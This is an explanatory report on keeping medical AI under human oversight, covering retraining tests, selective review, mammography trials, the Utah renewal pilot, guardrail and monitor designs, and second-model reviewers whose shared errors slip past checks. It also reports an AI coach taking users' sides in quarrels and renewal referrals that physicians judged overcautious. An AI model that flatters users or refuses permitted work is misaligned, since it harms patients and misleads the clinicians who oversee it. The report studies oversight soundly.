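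The FDA's guidance is far more specific about testing, including which versions to compare. The EU provisions don't specify how much accuracy a new version may lose, or whether a maker must compare it with the original, the last version or both. But the FDA's 2024 text has no separate rule on feedback loops, although the agency does ask about bias that retraining might introduce. EU makers have until August 2028 to work out the details.

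### What does waiting cost?

While a new version goes through its tests, clinicians keep using the old one, which drift may be making less accurate. Suppose a network loses $r$ points of sensitivity a year, retraining fully restores it, testing takes $L$ years and the maker releases a version every $T$ years. The average loss while the network is in use is

$$r\left(L + \frac{T}{2}\right)$$

If learning raises sensitivity by 2 points a year, three months of testing and a release every six months cause an average loss of 1 point. Monthly releases would reduce the loss to about 0.6 points, but the maker would run 12 tests a year instead of two, each of which could let through a worse version. Faster releases make little difference when testing takes three months, because even the newest version has learned nothing from the past three months.

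How fast real networks decline is uncertain. In the two admission simulations described earlier, retraining brought only modest gains. A cancer network might decline at a different rate and benefit less, since reliable answers take longer to arrive.

Retraining can also make a network less accurate. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, accuracy rose and fell over time, and each new version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain moments. Even the policy of comparing each new version with every approved version did not prevent harmful updates. Sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the whole run, compared with 71.2% if the maker had never updated. Something similar could happen if a maker retrained and tested a network during a pandemic and the usual patients then returned.

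The response to a sudden change should not wait months for the next release. If a hospital installs a new scanner and the network starts missing cancers, the hospital may have to stop using the network on those scans and go back to unaided reading until the maker has tested a fix.

Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy they tried could guarantee low error rates indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic tests approving updates in between. If a new version were released every six months, the experts would have about four to examine at each review. With weekly releases they would have more than 100, most of them already out of use.

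## Can the expert check only some of the cases?

Testing each version before release gives a hospital a rough idea of how often the network is wrong, but someone still has to decide which recommendations a clinician will check. In the earlier example, checking all 10,000 patients would take 500 hours, most of them spent on healthy patients whom the network had correctly cleared. A hospital could instead send a clinician only the cases where a check is likely to help.

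### When is a check worth its cost?

Under selective review, a case goes to a clinician when the expected harm of an unreviewed error is greater than the cost of the review. If $p$ is the probability that the network's output is wrong, $H$ is the harm such an error would do and $C$ is the cost of a review, the rule is to review when

$$pH > C$$

This assumes that the clinician catches every error and never overturns a correct output. A more realistic rule includes the clinician's catch rate $c$ and wrongful override rate $o$, as before, and the harm $H_o$ of a wrongful override:

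$$p\,c\,H > C + (1-p)\,o\,H_o$$

Suppose a review costs \$10, a missed case of the disease does \$50,000 of harm and a false alarm does \$500. The clinician catches 80% of errors but wrongly recalls 2% of the healthy patients whom the network cleared. In the earlier example, the network cleared 9,415 patients, 10 of whom were ill. Suppose the 8,000 with the lowest scores include only one of those 10:

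| Cleared patients | Chance that the network is wrong | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review, with false recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 with the lowest scores | 0.0125% | \$5 | \$20 |
| The other 1,415 | 0.64% | \$254 | \$20 |

The clinician should read the 1,415 cases and skip the 8,000. This saves 400 hours, but the clinician finds about 7.2 of the 10 missed patients instead of 8.

At the same prices, dismissing 80% of the false alarms among the 585 patients whom the network flagged would prevent about \$338 of harm per flag. But if the clinician also dismissed 10% of the correct flags, that would cause about \$769 of harm per flag, and the hospital would do better to act on the flags without review. With 80% of the false alarms dismissed, review is worthwhile only if the clinician dismisses fewer than about 4.3% of the correct flags.

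These prices are invented, and no dataset can supply the most important one, the harm of a missed case. A hospital that put that harm above \$200,000 would have to review all 9,415 cleared patients.

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The rule needs $p$ for each patient, and the obvious place to get it is the network's score. A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it works as one only if the network is calibrated, meaning that among all patients who receive the score $s$, a share $s$ have the disease:

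$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

If a calibrated network gives 1,000 nodules a score of 0.30, about 300 of them are malignant.

A network can rank patients well without being calibrated. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but it would make the calculation above wrong. Suppose the scores imply that one in 8,000 of the lowest-scoring patients is ill when the true figure is one in 800. Each review would then prevent \$50 of harm instead of \$5, and the hospital would be skipping 8,000 patients whose cases it should review.

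Calibration can also fail when a network moves to a new clinic. For example, a network might be calibrated in a referral centre where 20% of nodules are malignant. If malignant nodules look the same everywhere, a nodule that scores 0.50 has a 50% chance of being malignant there, but only about a 17% chance in a clinic where 5% are malignant.

A maker can recalibrate the scores by comparing them with reference diagnoses from the new clinic. This works well for common outcomes but is much harder for the patients whose review the hospital most wants to skip, since checking a claimed risk of one in 8,000 takes tens of thousands of patients. A network can also be calibrated on average while its scores are too low for one group of patients and too high for another.

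### Confidence thresholds

The simplest form of selective review puts two thresholds on the network's score. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, the hospital would follow the network's output when the score is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and send all other cases to a clinician. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) consider such thresholds problematic because deep networks are poorly calibrated. A network may give a score of 0.99 to an image unlike any in its training data.

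They also tried training 50 copies of a network from different random starting weights and deferring the patients on whom the copies disagreed. On chest X-rays this was useless, because all 50 copies gave the same diagnosis for every patient. They weren't all right, though. For pneumothorax, a single network had an F1 score of only 0.63. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and its maximum is 1.)

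Liu and colleagues propose adding another network, which takes the 50 scores and measures of their uncertainty and learns whether to diagnose or defer. For fluid around the lung, this method deferred 36% of all patients and reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest. A similar method without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69%. To cut its error rate to about 1%, the new method had to defer roughly 70% of patients. The data contained about as many ill patients as healthy ones, so these rates wouldn't apply to a screening programme.

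### CoDoC: learning when the clinician does better

A confidence threshold does not account for the clinician. If a case is hard for both the network and the clinician, as in the lung pathology trial, deferring it to the clinician takes time and may not improve the diagnosis.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* with CoDoC, a program developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC learns the scores at which clinicians outperform the network, without changing the diagnostic network itself. For each past case, it needs only the network's score, the clinician's opinion and the reference diagnosis.

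For any narrow band of scores, CoDoC estimates how much sensitivity and specificity would change if clinicians decided those cases instead of the network. It defers the band when

$$\lambda \, \Delta\text{sensitivity} + (1 - \lambda)\, \Delta\text{specificity} > 0$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past cases, including 100 cancers, and the network flags scores of 0.50 or more. The band from 0.40 to 0.50 contains 10 cancers and 300 healthy patients, all of whom the network clears. Clinicians flagged 7 of these cancers and 30 of the healthy patients. Deferring this band to the clinicians would raise sensitivity by 7 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.3, so with $\lambda$ at 0.5, CoDoC defers it. The band below 0.10 contains one cancer and 6,000 healthy patients. The clinicians also missed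 that cancer, and they wrongly flagged 120 of the healthy patients. Deferring this band would only add false alarms, so CoDoC leaves it to the network.

Each band contains so few cancers that chance strongly affects the counts. CoDoC smooths them by also using cases with similar scores to estimate each score. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets but beat a direct search for the best thresholds on a small American one.

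CoDoC was tested on mammograms from 25,856 British women. When it deferred to the usual two readers, with a third opinion where needed, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for human double reading alone. Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh, but not on the two most accurate. To find out whether any other rule based on the score could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the same cases they used to test it. This should have given it an unfair advantage, but it still gained almost nothing. The radiologists were much less accurate than these two systems, and the scores didn't identify a group of cases where the radiologists did better.

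All of this was simulated on past cases, in a setting that Google DeepMind (2023) described as hypothetical. The clinicians' opinions came from ordinary work, where most women are healthy. A radiologist who received only deferred cases would know that each one was doubtful and might read them differently. CoDoC would also need fresh data if the AI's scores shifted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a shift when investigators ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect care, and they had to recalibrate the threshold. That study didn't test deferral, but CoDoC also uses score thresholds to decide which cases to defer.

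### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, and the hospital chooses how often the set may leave out the right one. The method mathematically guarantees that limit, even if the network's scores are not calibrated. The hospital could act on the network's output when the set contains a single diagnosis and call a clinician otherwise.

The maker takes $n$ cases that the network didn't see in training and whose reference diagnoses are known. It gives each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. If the hospital accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, the maker sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. A new patient's set then includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus the network's probability is no larger than the picked score.

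With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the maker picks the 90th value. If that value is 0.70, a diagnosis stays in the set when the network gives it a probability of at least 0.30. A nodule with 0.85 for cancer and 0.15 for benign gets a single diagnosis, cancer. A nodule with 0.55 for cancer and 0.45 for benign gets both diagnoses and goes to a clinician.

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct diagnosis is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

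Exchangeability is the assumption that the 99 old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under this assumption, the new patient's value is equally likely to take any place among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The guarantee covers all patients together, so the error rate can be higher among those who get a single diagnosis, whom no clinician sees. Suppose a 90% guarantee permits 100 errors among 1,000 patients, and 600 of those patients get both diagnoses. Those 600 sets can't be wrong, so all 100 errors could fall among the other 400 patients, an error rate of 25%. If only 1% of patients are ill, the method could also miss every one of them and still meet a 99% guarantee. A maker can fix this second problem by calculating a separate cut-off from ill patients alone, but a 99% guarantee for them requires at least 99 confirmed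 cases.

Drift can break the guarantee because new patients no longer resemble the old ones. If a hospital buys a scanner with noisier images, the network may do worse on new patients than on any of the stored cases. Learning also breaks the guarantee, because the stored values no longer apply after an update. The maker then has to run the stored cases again, and the network must not have learned from any of them. This is manageable with two releases a year but not when the network changes after every patient. Some versions of the method adjust the cut-off as errors come to light, but they depend on getting the correct diagnosis quickly.

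### Breast screening: the second reader in Sweden

The strongest evidence on selective review in actual care comes from mammography. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so a screening program can drop one reading and still have a person look at every case.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms would get a second reading, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. In the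 control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a control group. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with no significant increase in false positives.

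Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, since some might never have caused harm. A more useful measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it didn't prove a reduction.

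Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, some of those extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.

MASAI supports dropping the second reading for most women when the first reader has AI help. It can't separate the effect of removing the second reader from the effect of giving the first reader AI help. It also provides little evidence about less experienced radiologists, because a single unit did all the reading and only people with more than two years' experience could read alone.

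### PRAIM and the unread mammogram

The German PRAIM study bears more closely on whether some mammograms could be left unread. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The program tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, but two radiologists still read every one. If a radiologist using the program judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted another look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

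Per 1,000 women, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women. But they chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, which is less convincing than random assignment. The maker also updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results are an average over several versions.

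In the AI group, the program tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

The review rule can be tried on the real counts for those 20 cancers. Readers took 39 seconds on average over a mammogram tagged as normal, so two readings of each would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer. At the invented price of \$10 for 3 minutes, that is \$34,000 per cancer. The readings also led to 1,885 recalls that found no cancer, which at \$500 each add \$47,000 per cancer. The total of \$81,000 is more than the \$50,000 assigned to the harm of a missed cancer in the example, so under the rule these mammograms would go unread. A hospital that put that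 harm at \$100,000 would keep reading them.

The 20 include only cancers that radiologists found. Any that the program and both readers missed would appear later, and the published results don't include the two to three years of follow-up needed to count them.

| Evidence | Which human readings went | Mammograms that nobody read |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, a randomised trial | Second readings for scores 1–9 | None |
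| PRAIM, an observational study | None | None |
| PRAIM, calculated scenario | All readings of mammograms tagged normal | 57% |
| CoDoC, a simulation on past British cases | All readings of cases not deferred | Most |

### Devices that work without review of each case

Some devices already give diagnoses that no clinician checks. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the back of the eye. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, which is a simple form of deferral.

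In the trial behind the authorisation, the device had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90% for retinopathy that was more than mild. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients had it, the device would find 87 and miss 13. It would also refer about 90 patients who didn't have it. Specialists then examine everyone the device refers, so they check the positive results but not the 13 missed cases.

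Several things reduce the harm from those misses. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who haven't been diagnosed with retinopathy. It excludes pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The disease usually develops slowly, so a test the following year gives another chance to find it. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, and they may get no result at all if they don't get an unreviewed one. None of this helps a patient with a different eye disease, such as glaucoma, which the device doesn't look for.

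The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and people report the rest. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on past X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. It would have cleared as normal 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones.

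The software's sensitivity was 99%, but about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. Only one of the 10 abnormal X-rays it cleared showed a critical abnormality, and the radiologists' original reports had missed a much larger share of the abnormal X-rays. The workload saving was also small, at under 9%. A clinic with mostly healthy patients would save more time, and fewer of the X-rays the software cleared would be abnormal.

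### Random audit

A hospital that stops reviewing every case can still check a random sample afterwards. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor checks 300 random cases and finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 3 minutes per case, the audit takes 15 hours.

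A 1% error rate isn't reassuring for a rare disease. If 1% of patients are ill, a program that cleared everyone would be wrong 1% of the time. In the example with 10,000 patients, a random sample of 300 cleared patients would include none of the 10 missed ones 73% of the time. To show that fewer than one in 4,000 clearances is wrong, the expert would have to check about 12,000 cases without finding an error, which would take 600 hours. The hospital would learn more about misses by testing the network on 300 patients with confirmed disease. If the network flagged all 300, it would probably be missing fewer than 1% of such patients.

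The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only a share $c$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(nc)$. For example, if an auditor who catches 30% of errors finds none in 300 cases, this shows only that the error rate is below about 3.3%. Auditors can catch more errors by comparing the output with a reference diagnosis instead of taking another quick look at the same image.

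The 300 cases must also come from one version of the network, which is difficult if the network updates every week. Even with a locked model, the audit happens after the hospital has acted, so it measures the error rate but doesn't protect the patients in the sample.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a plan for prescription renewals in which review becomes lighter as results come in. Although it doesn't involve diagnosis, it is one of the few public examples of such a plan. Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can renew a prescription written by a licensed clinician, but not start a new one, change the treatment or handle controlled drugs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).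 The state waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes three phases. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the system proves safe, physicians review each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the last phase, they check only a random sample.

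Accounts differ on how many cases the first phase needs. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, gives 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose cases physicians review afterwards. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 error-free cases would put the error rate below 1.2%, but if they were spread evenly over ten classes, with 25 cases in each, the error rate in any one class could be as high as about 11%.

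The results so far are mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

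That makes 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests, and a physician would have held up about 65 of them. If physicians checked a random 5% of renewals, they would see about three of those 65, and the other 62 would go through. That may be acceptable, since the state has received no reports of serious safety incidents and Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state has begun an independent review.

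The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, arguing that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years. An audit that checked only whether each renewal was permissible could miss this harm, because every renewal can be permissible even when the patient would have done better on another drug.

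Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems have signed on. The first phase of Doctronic's pilot was still under way when the state published the five-month results in May, so those results can't show how well random sampling works. A diagnostic version would also need longer phases, because a cancer that the network missed may not come to light for a year, whereas a physician reviewing a renewal can see immediately that a laboratory result is missing.

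## Can the check be moved to another time or given to a machine?

In the second phase of Utah's pilot, physicians still review every renewal, but only after the system has issued it. A hospital that can't review each recommendation on the spot can similarly let staff act on the result and review it afterwards. It can also hold the result until a physician is free, or leave part of the checking to software.

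### Holding back the advice until a physician has read the case

g-AMIE, an experimental system from Google, interviews a patient by text about symptoms and medical history without offering a diagnosis or any advice on treatment. It then writes a note for a physician, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician reads these next to the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until then.

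The physician can therefore do the review at any convenient time. In the busier clinic described earlier, a case took an hour on average to get through the queue. That delay hardly matters to a patient who expects a message by the evening, but it could seriously harm a patient with a stroke, so this arrangement suits only cases that can wait. Live supervision is much more demanding. With Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the number of conversations depends on how many doctors are on duty.

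Worried patients tend to ask what is wrong with them, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may answer. g-AMIE therefore has a second program, the guardrail agent, which screens each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply up to three times.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor went through the same case three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of physicians graded the results.

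| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by a language model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

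It is unclear how much the review in the last row achieved. Editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The graders found no significant improvement in the quality of care from editing, and in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and graders may have had different settings in mind, and that training the reviewers would have helped.

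Reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had got wrong or made up, which they could check against the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But the transcript can't provide answers to questions that g-AMIE didn't ask. It asked about 64% of the warning signs listed for each case, more than either group of clinicians, and a good clinician wouldn't be expected to cover them all. Reviewers couldn't contact the patient directly to ask about the rest. By the standard of independent review set out earlier, the reviewing physician is free to disagree but has only the data that the system collected.

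Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving is uncertain because the two times come from separate studies.

The simulation probably also makes the system look better than it is. Actors work from a script with a known diagnosis, while real patients may forget symptoms, contradict themselves or have two illnesses at once. The clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, by text and without giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues, all of whom worked for Google's parent company, say the study likely underestimates the clinicians.

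### Review after the event

A hospital can also let the output take effect and review it later. The largest recent example comes from mental health coaching, not diagnosis, so it is useful mainly for how it selects cases to review. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations between an AI coach and people who were seeing therapists through the US company Grow Therapy. The coach has instructions not to diagnose or prescribe.

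A language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians then read a selection. They give priority to conversations with a safety event, sample low-scoring and unusually long ones at higher rates, and add a random sample of the rest. They confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the software flagged as in the others.

This makes the clinicians' reading time more productive, but it doesn't mean that most of the poor conversations are among those flagged. If the software flags a share $f$ of conversations, and these are $r$ times as likely to be poor as the rest, then the flagged ones contain this share of all the poor conversations:

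$$\frac{fr}{fr + 1 - f}$$

If $r$ is 4 and the software flags 10% of conversations, it flags 31% of the poor ones. Clinicians would see any of the other 69% only through the random sample. The software would have to flag 20% of all conversations to include half of the poor ones.

Later review is good at finding patterns. Clinicians noticed that the safety software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted its threshold. They also noticed that the coach tended to take the user's side in quarrels. The developers traced this partly to the model seeing too much of the earlier conversation, so they reduced the amount it could see. A clinician who approved one reply at a time could easily have missed this tendency, because each sympathetic reply might look reasonable. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises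 it, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

#### Which harms can a later review reverse?

A later review can prevent a lasting harm only if

$$D + R < T$$

where $D$ is the delay before the review, $R$ is the time needed to reach the patient and correct the mistake, and $T$ is the time from the recommendation until the harm becomes permanent.

If the network misses a slow-growing thyroid cancer, $T$ may be months, so a review the next day leaves plenty of time to call the patient back. An endocrinologist can also cancel an unnecessary biopsy booked for next week, but can't undo a bleed from one already done. For sepsis or a blocked artery in the brain, $T$ may be an hour or less, so a reviewer the next day could only explain what went wrong.

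$R$ is easy to overlook. A hospital may find an error within a day and then take three weeks to contact the patient, especially if nobody is responsible for calling.

#### What the record leaves out

Later reviewers also depend on what someone wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading those records can be. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

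The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards rated the revised plans more highly. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

The working paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and a physician's own plan isn't always right. Still, the laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. An audit of records alone may rate software highly for improving the notes when the care has stayed the same.

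### Automatic checks during use

Some checks are simple enough to run on every case without delaying anyone. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, describes one called a safety bag, a separate monitor built to a different specification from the main system. The monitor prevents unsafe actions without trying to work out the best action. For instance, a network might calculate the dose for a drug pump while the monitor blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

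The monitor is separate from the part that learns, so an update to the network can't change it. The same is true of the fixed rule, described earlier, against clearing a patient whose scan is missing.

#### Monitoring a network that learns in flight

In the early 2000s, researchers at West Virginia University worked with NASA funding on a harder case, an experimental flight control system for the F-15 fighter. The system contained a network that learned during flight to keep the aircraft controllable after a part failed. The network kept changing, and nobody could review its adjustments in time.

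Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, proposed several monitors around the network. The first was a novelty detector, which compares new data with data from normal flight. In its simplest form, it finds the smallest sphere that contains the normal data, with centre $a$ and radius $R$, and accepts a new reading $z$ only if

$$\lVert z - a \rVert^2 \le R^2$$

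In a medical version, suppose the maker measures the brightness and sharpness of ultrasound frames, both scaled so that a typical frame scores 0, and the detector rejects any frame more than 2.5 from the centre. A frame that scores 2 on both is about 2.8 from the centre, so the detector rejects it. Neither score is suspicious alone, but the combination is unusual. Real data seldom form a sphere, so the method used in the F-15 work first transforms the data, which lets the boundary take other shapes.

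The West Virginia team derived the boundary from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, then simulated two failures, a jammed tail surface and the loss of half of a control surface on one wing. The novelty measure was highest after each failure. Other monitors, which tracked whether the network's learning was settling, spiked at the moment of failure, when the network's output was least trustworthy. After the tail failure, they fell back towards zero within about 50 readings, or two and a half seconds. The design also included safety monitors to keep unsafe adjustments from reaching the aircraft's controller.

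In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) combined the novelty detector with a validity index, a score for how far to trust each network output. The score was low where the network had seen little similar data or hadn't yet learned it well. The two measures complement each other because the network can still give a poorly supported output for a familiar input. The experiments used simulated flights, so they provide little evidence of how often the monitors would raise false alarms over years of ordinary flying.

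#### What carries over to diagnosis

A machine can do the input check fairly well. A detector could reject a blurred frame, a scan of the wrong body part or an image from an unfamiliar scanner before the network gives a score. The eye-screening device described earlier similarly rejects poor photographs. The system could also use a validity score to defer a case to a clinician when the network has learned from few similar patients.

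Output limits work much less well for diagnostic networks than for aircraft. An engineer can define adjustments that no aircraft should ever make, but "benign" and "malignant" are each right for some patients. There isn't a safe default either, because flagging everyone would cause needless biopsies and clearing everyone would miss every cancer. A monitor can still block impossible outputs, such as a nodule measured as wider than the patient's neck.

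Feedback is also far slower than in an aircraft, which shows within seconds whether it is responding properly. A cancer that looks like an ordinary benign nodule would pass both the input and output checks, yet this is the kind of case in which a patient most needs a second opinion.

The hospital can run the same 100 stored images through the network every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. This check works only on locked models, whose scores should match exactly. A difference would reveal a fault or an unannounced update.

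### Control charts for drift

Drift is hard to see in a single case, but it may show up in a running count. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots such a count over time and raises an alarm when it moves further from its usual level than chance would easily explain.

In the example with 10,000 patients, the network flagged 585 of them, or 5.85%. A hospital that sees 700 patients a week would therefore expect about 41 flags. For $n$ patients and a usual rate $p$, the standard alarm limits are

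$$np \pm 3\sqrt{np(1-p)} = 41 \pm 18.6$$

The hospital would investigate any week with 60 or more flags, or 22 or fewer. If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once every seven years.

Suppose a new scanner causes the network to flag 8% of healthy patients instead of 5%. The hospital would expect about 62 flags a week and would have roughly an 86% chance of an alarm within two weeks, without waiting for biopsy results. The alarm would give the hospital a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the network had got worse, since a real rise in disease could have the same effect.

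The same chart would almost certainly not show a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Because so few patients are ill, the expected number of flags would drop only from 41.0 to 40.3 a week. To detect this fall, the hospital still needs confirmed diagnoses, with the 69 cases and 138 days calculated earlier.

A chart also needs a stable starting level. A better network may produce a different number of flags, so the hospital has to work out a new starting level after each update. A chart is therefore of little use when the network is updated weekly.

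### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read every output within seconds and without fatigue. It does best when its task is narrower than the first model's. g-AMIE's guardrail agent only has to judge whether a reply contains individual advice, which is much easier than deciding whether a diagnosis is right. Physicians still thought one in ten conversations contained some advice, though they weren't definite about any of them.

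The AI coach at Grow Therapy has a similar monitor. A second language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and notifies the therapist. Scult and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to judge a low-scoring conversation problematic if the monitor had already intervened, apparently because the intervention had fixed the problem. But the monitor also caused the unnecessary crisis referrals, so people need to check it too.

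Checking a diagnosis with a second model is harder because both models may make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Each is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and a clinician reads every case on which they disagree.

| | Errors are independent | Half of the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the models disagree | 950 | 500 |
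| First model's errors sent to the clinician | 475 | 250 |
| Errors that both models make | 25 | 250 |

If a hospital knew only how often the models agreed, the pair with shared errors would look better. That pair would also give the clinician less to read, but it would let through ten times as many errors.

Shared training data is a common reason two networks make the same mistake. If radiologists overlooked some small collapsed lungs in a collection of X-rays and labeled those patients healthy, two networks trained on that collection will both tend to overlook small collapsed lungs too. If the collection contains no examples of a rare tumour, neither network could have learned to recognize it from those X-rays. Two language models from different companies may also have learned from many of the same websites and textbooks.

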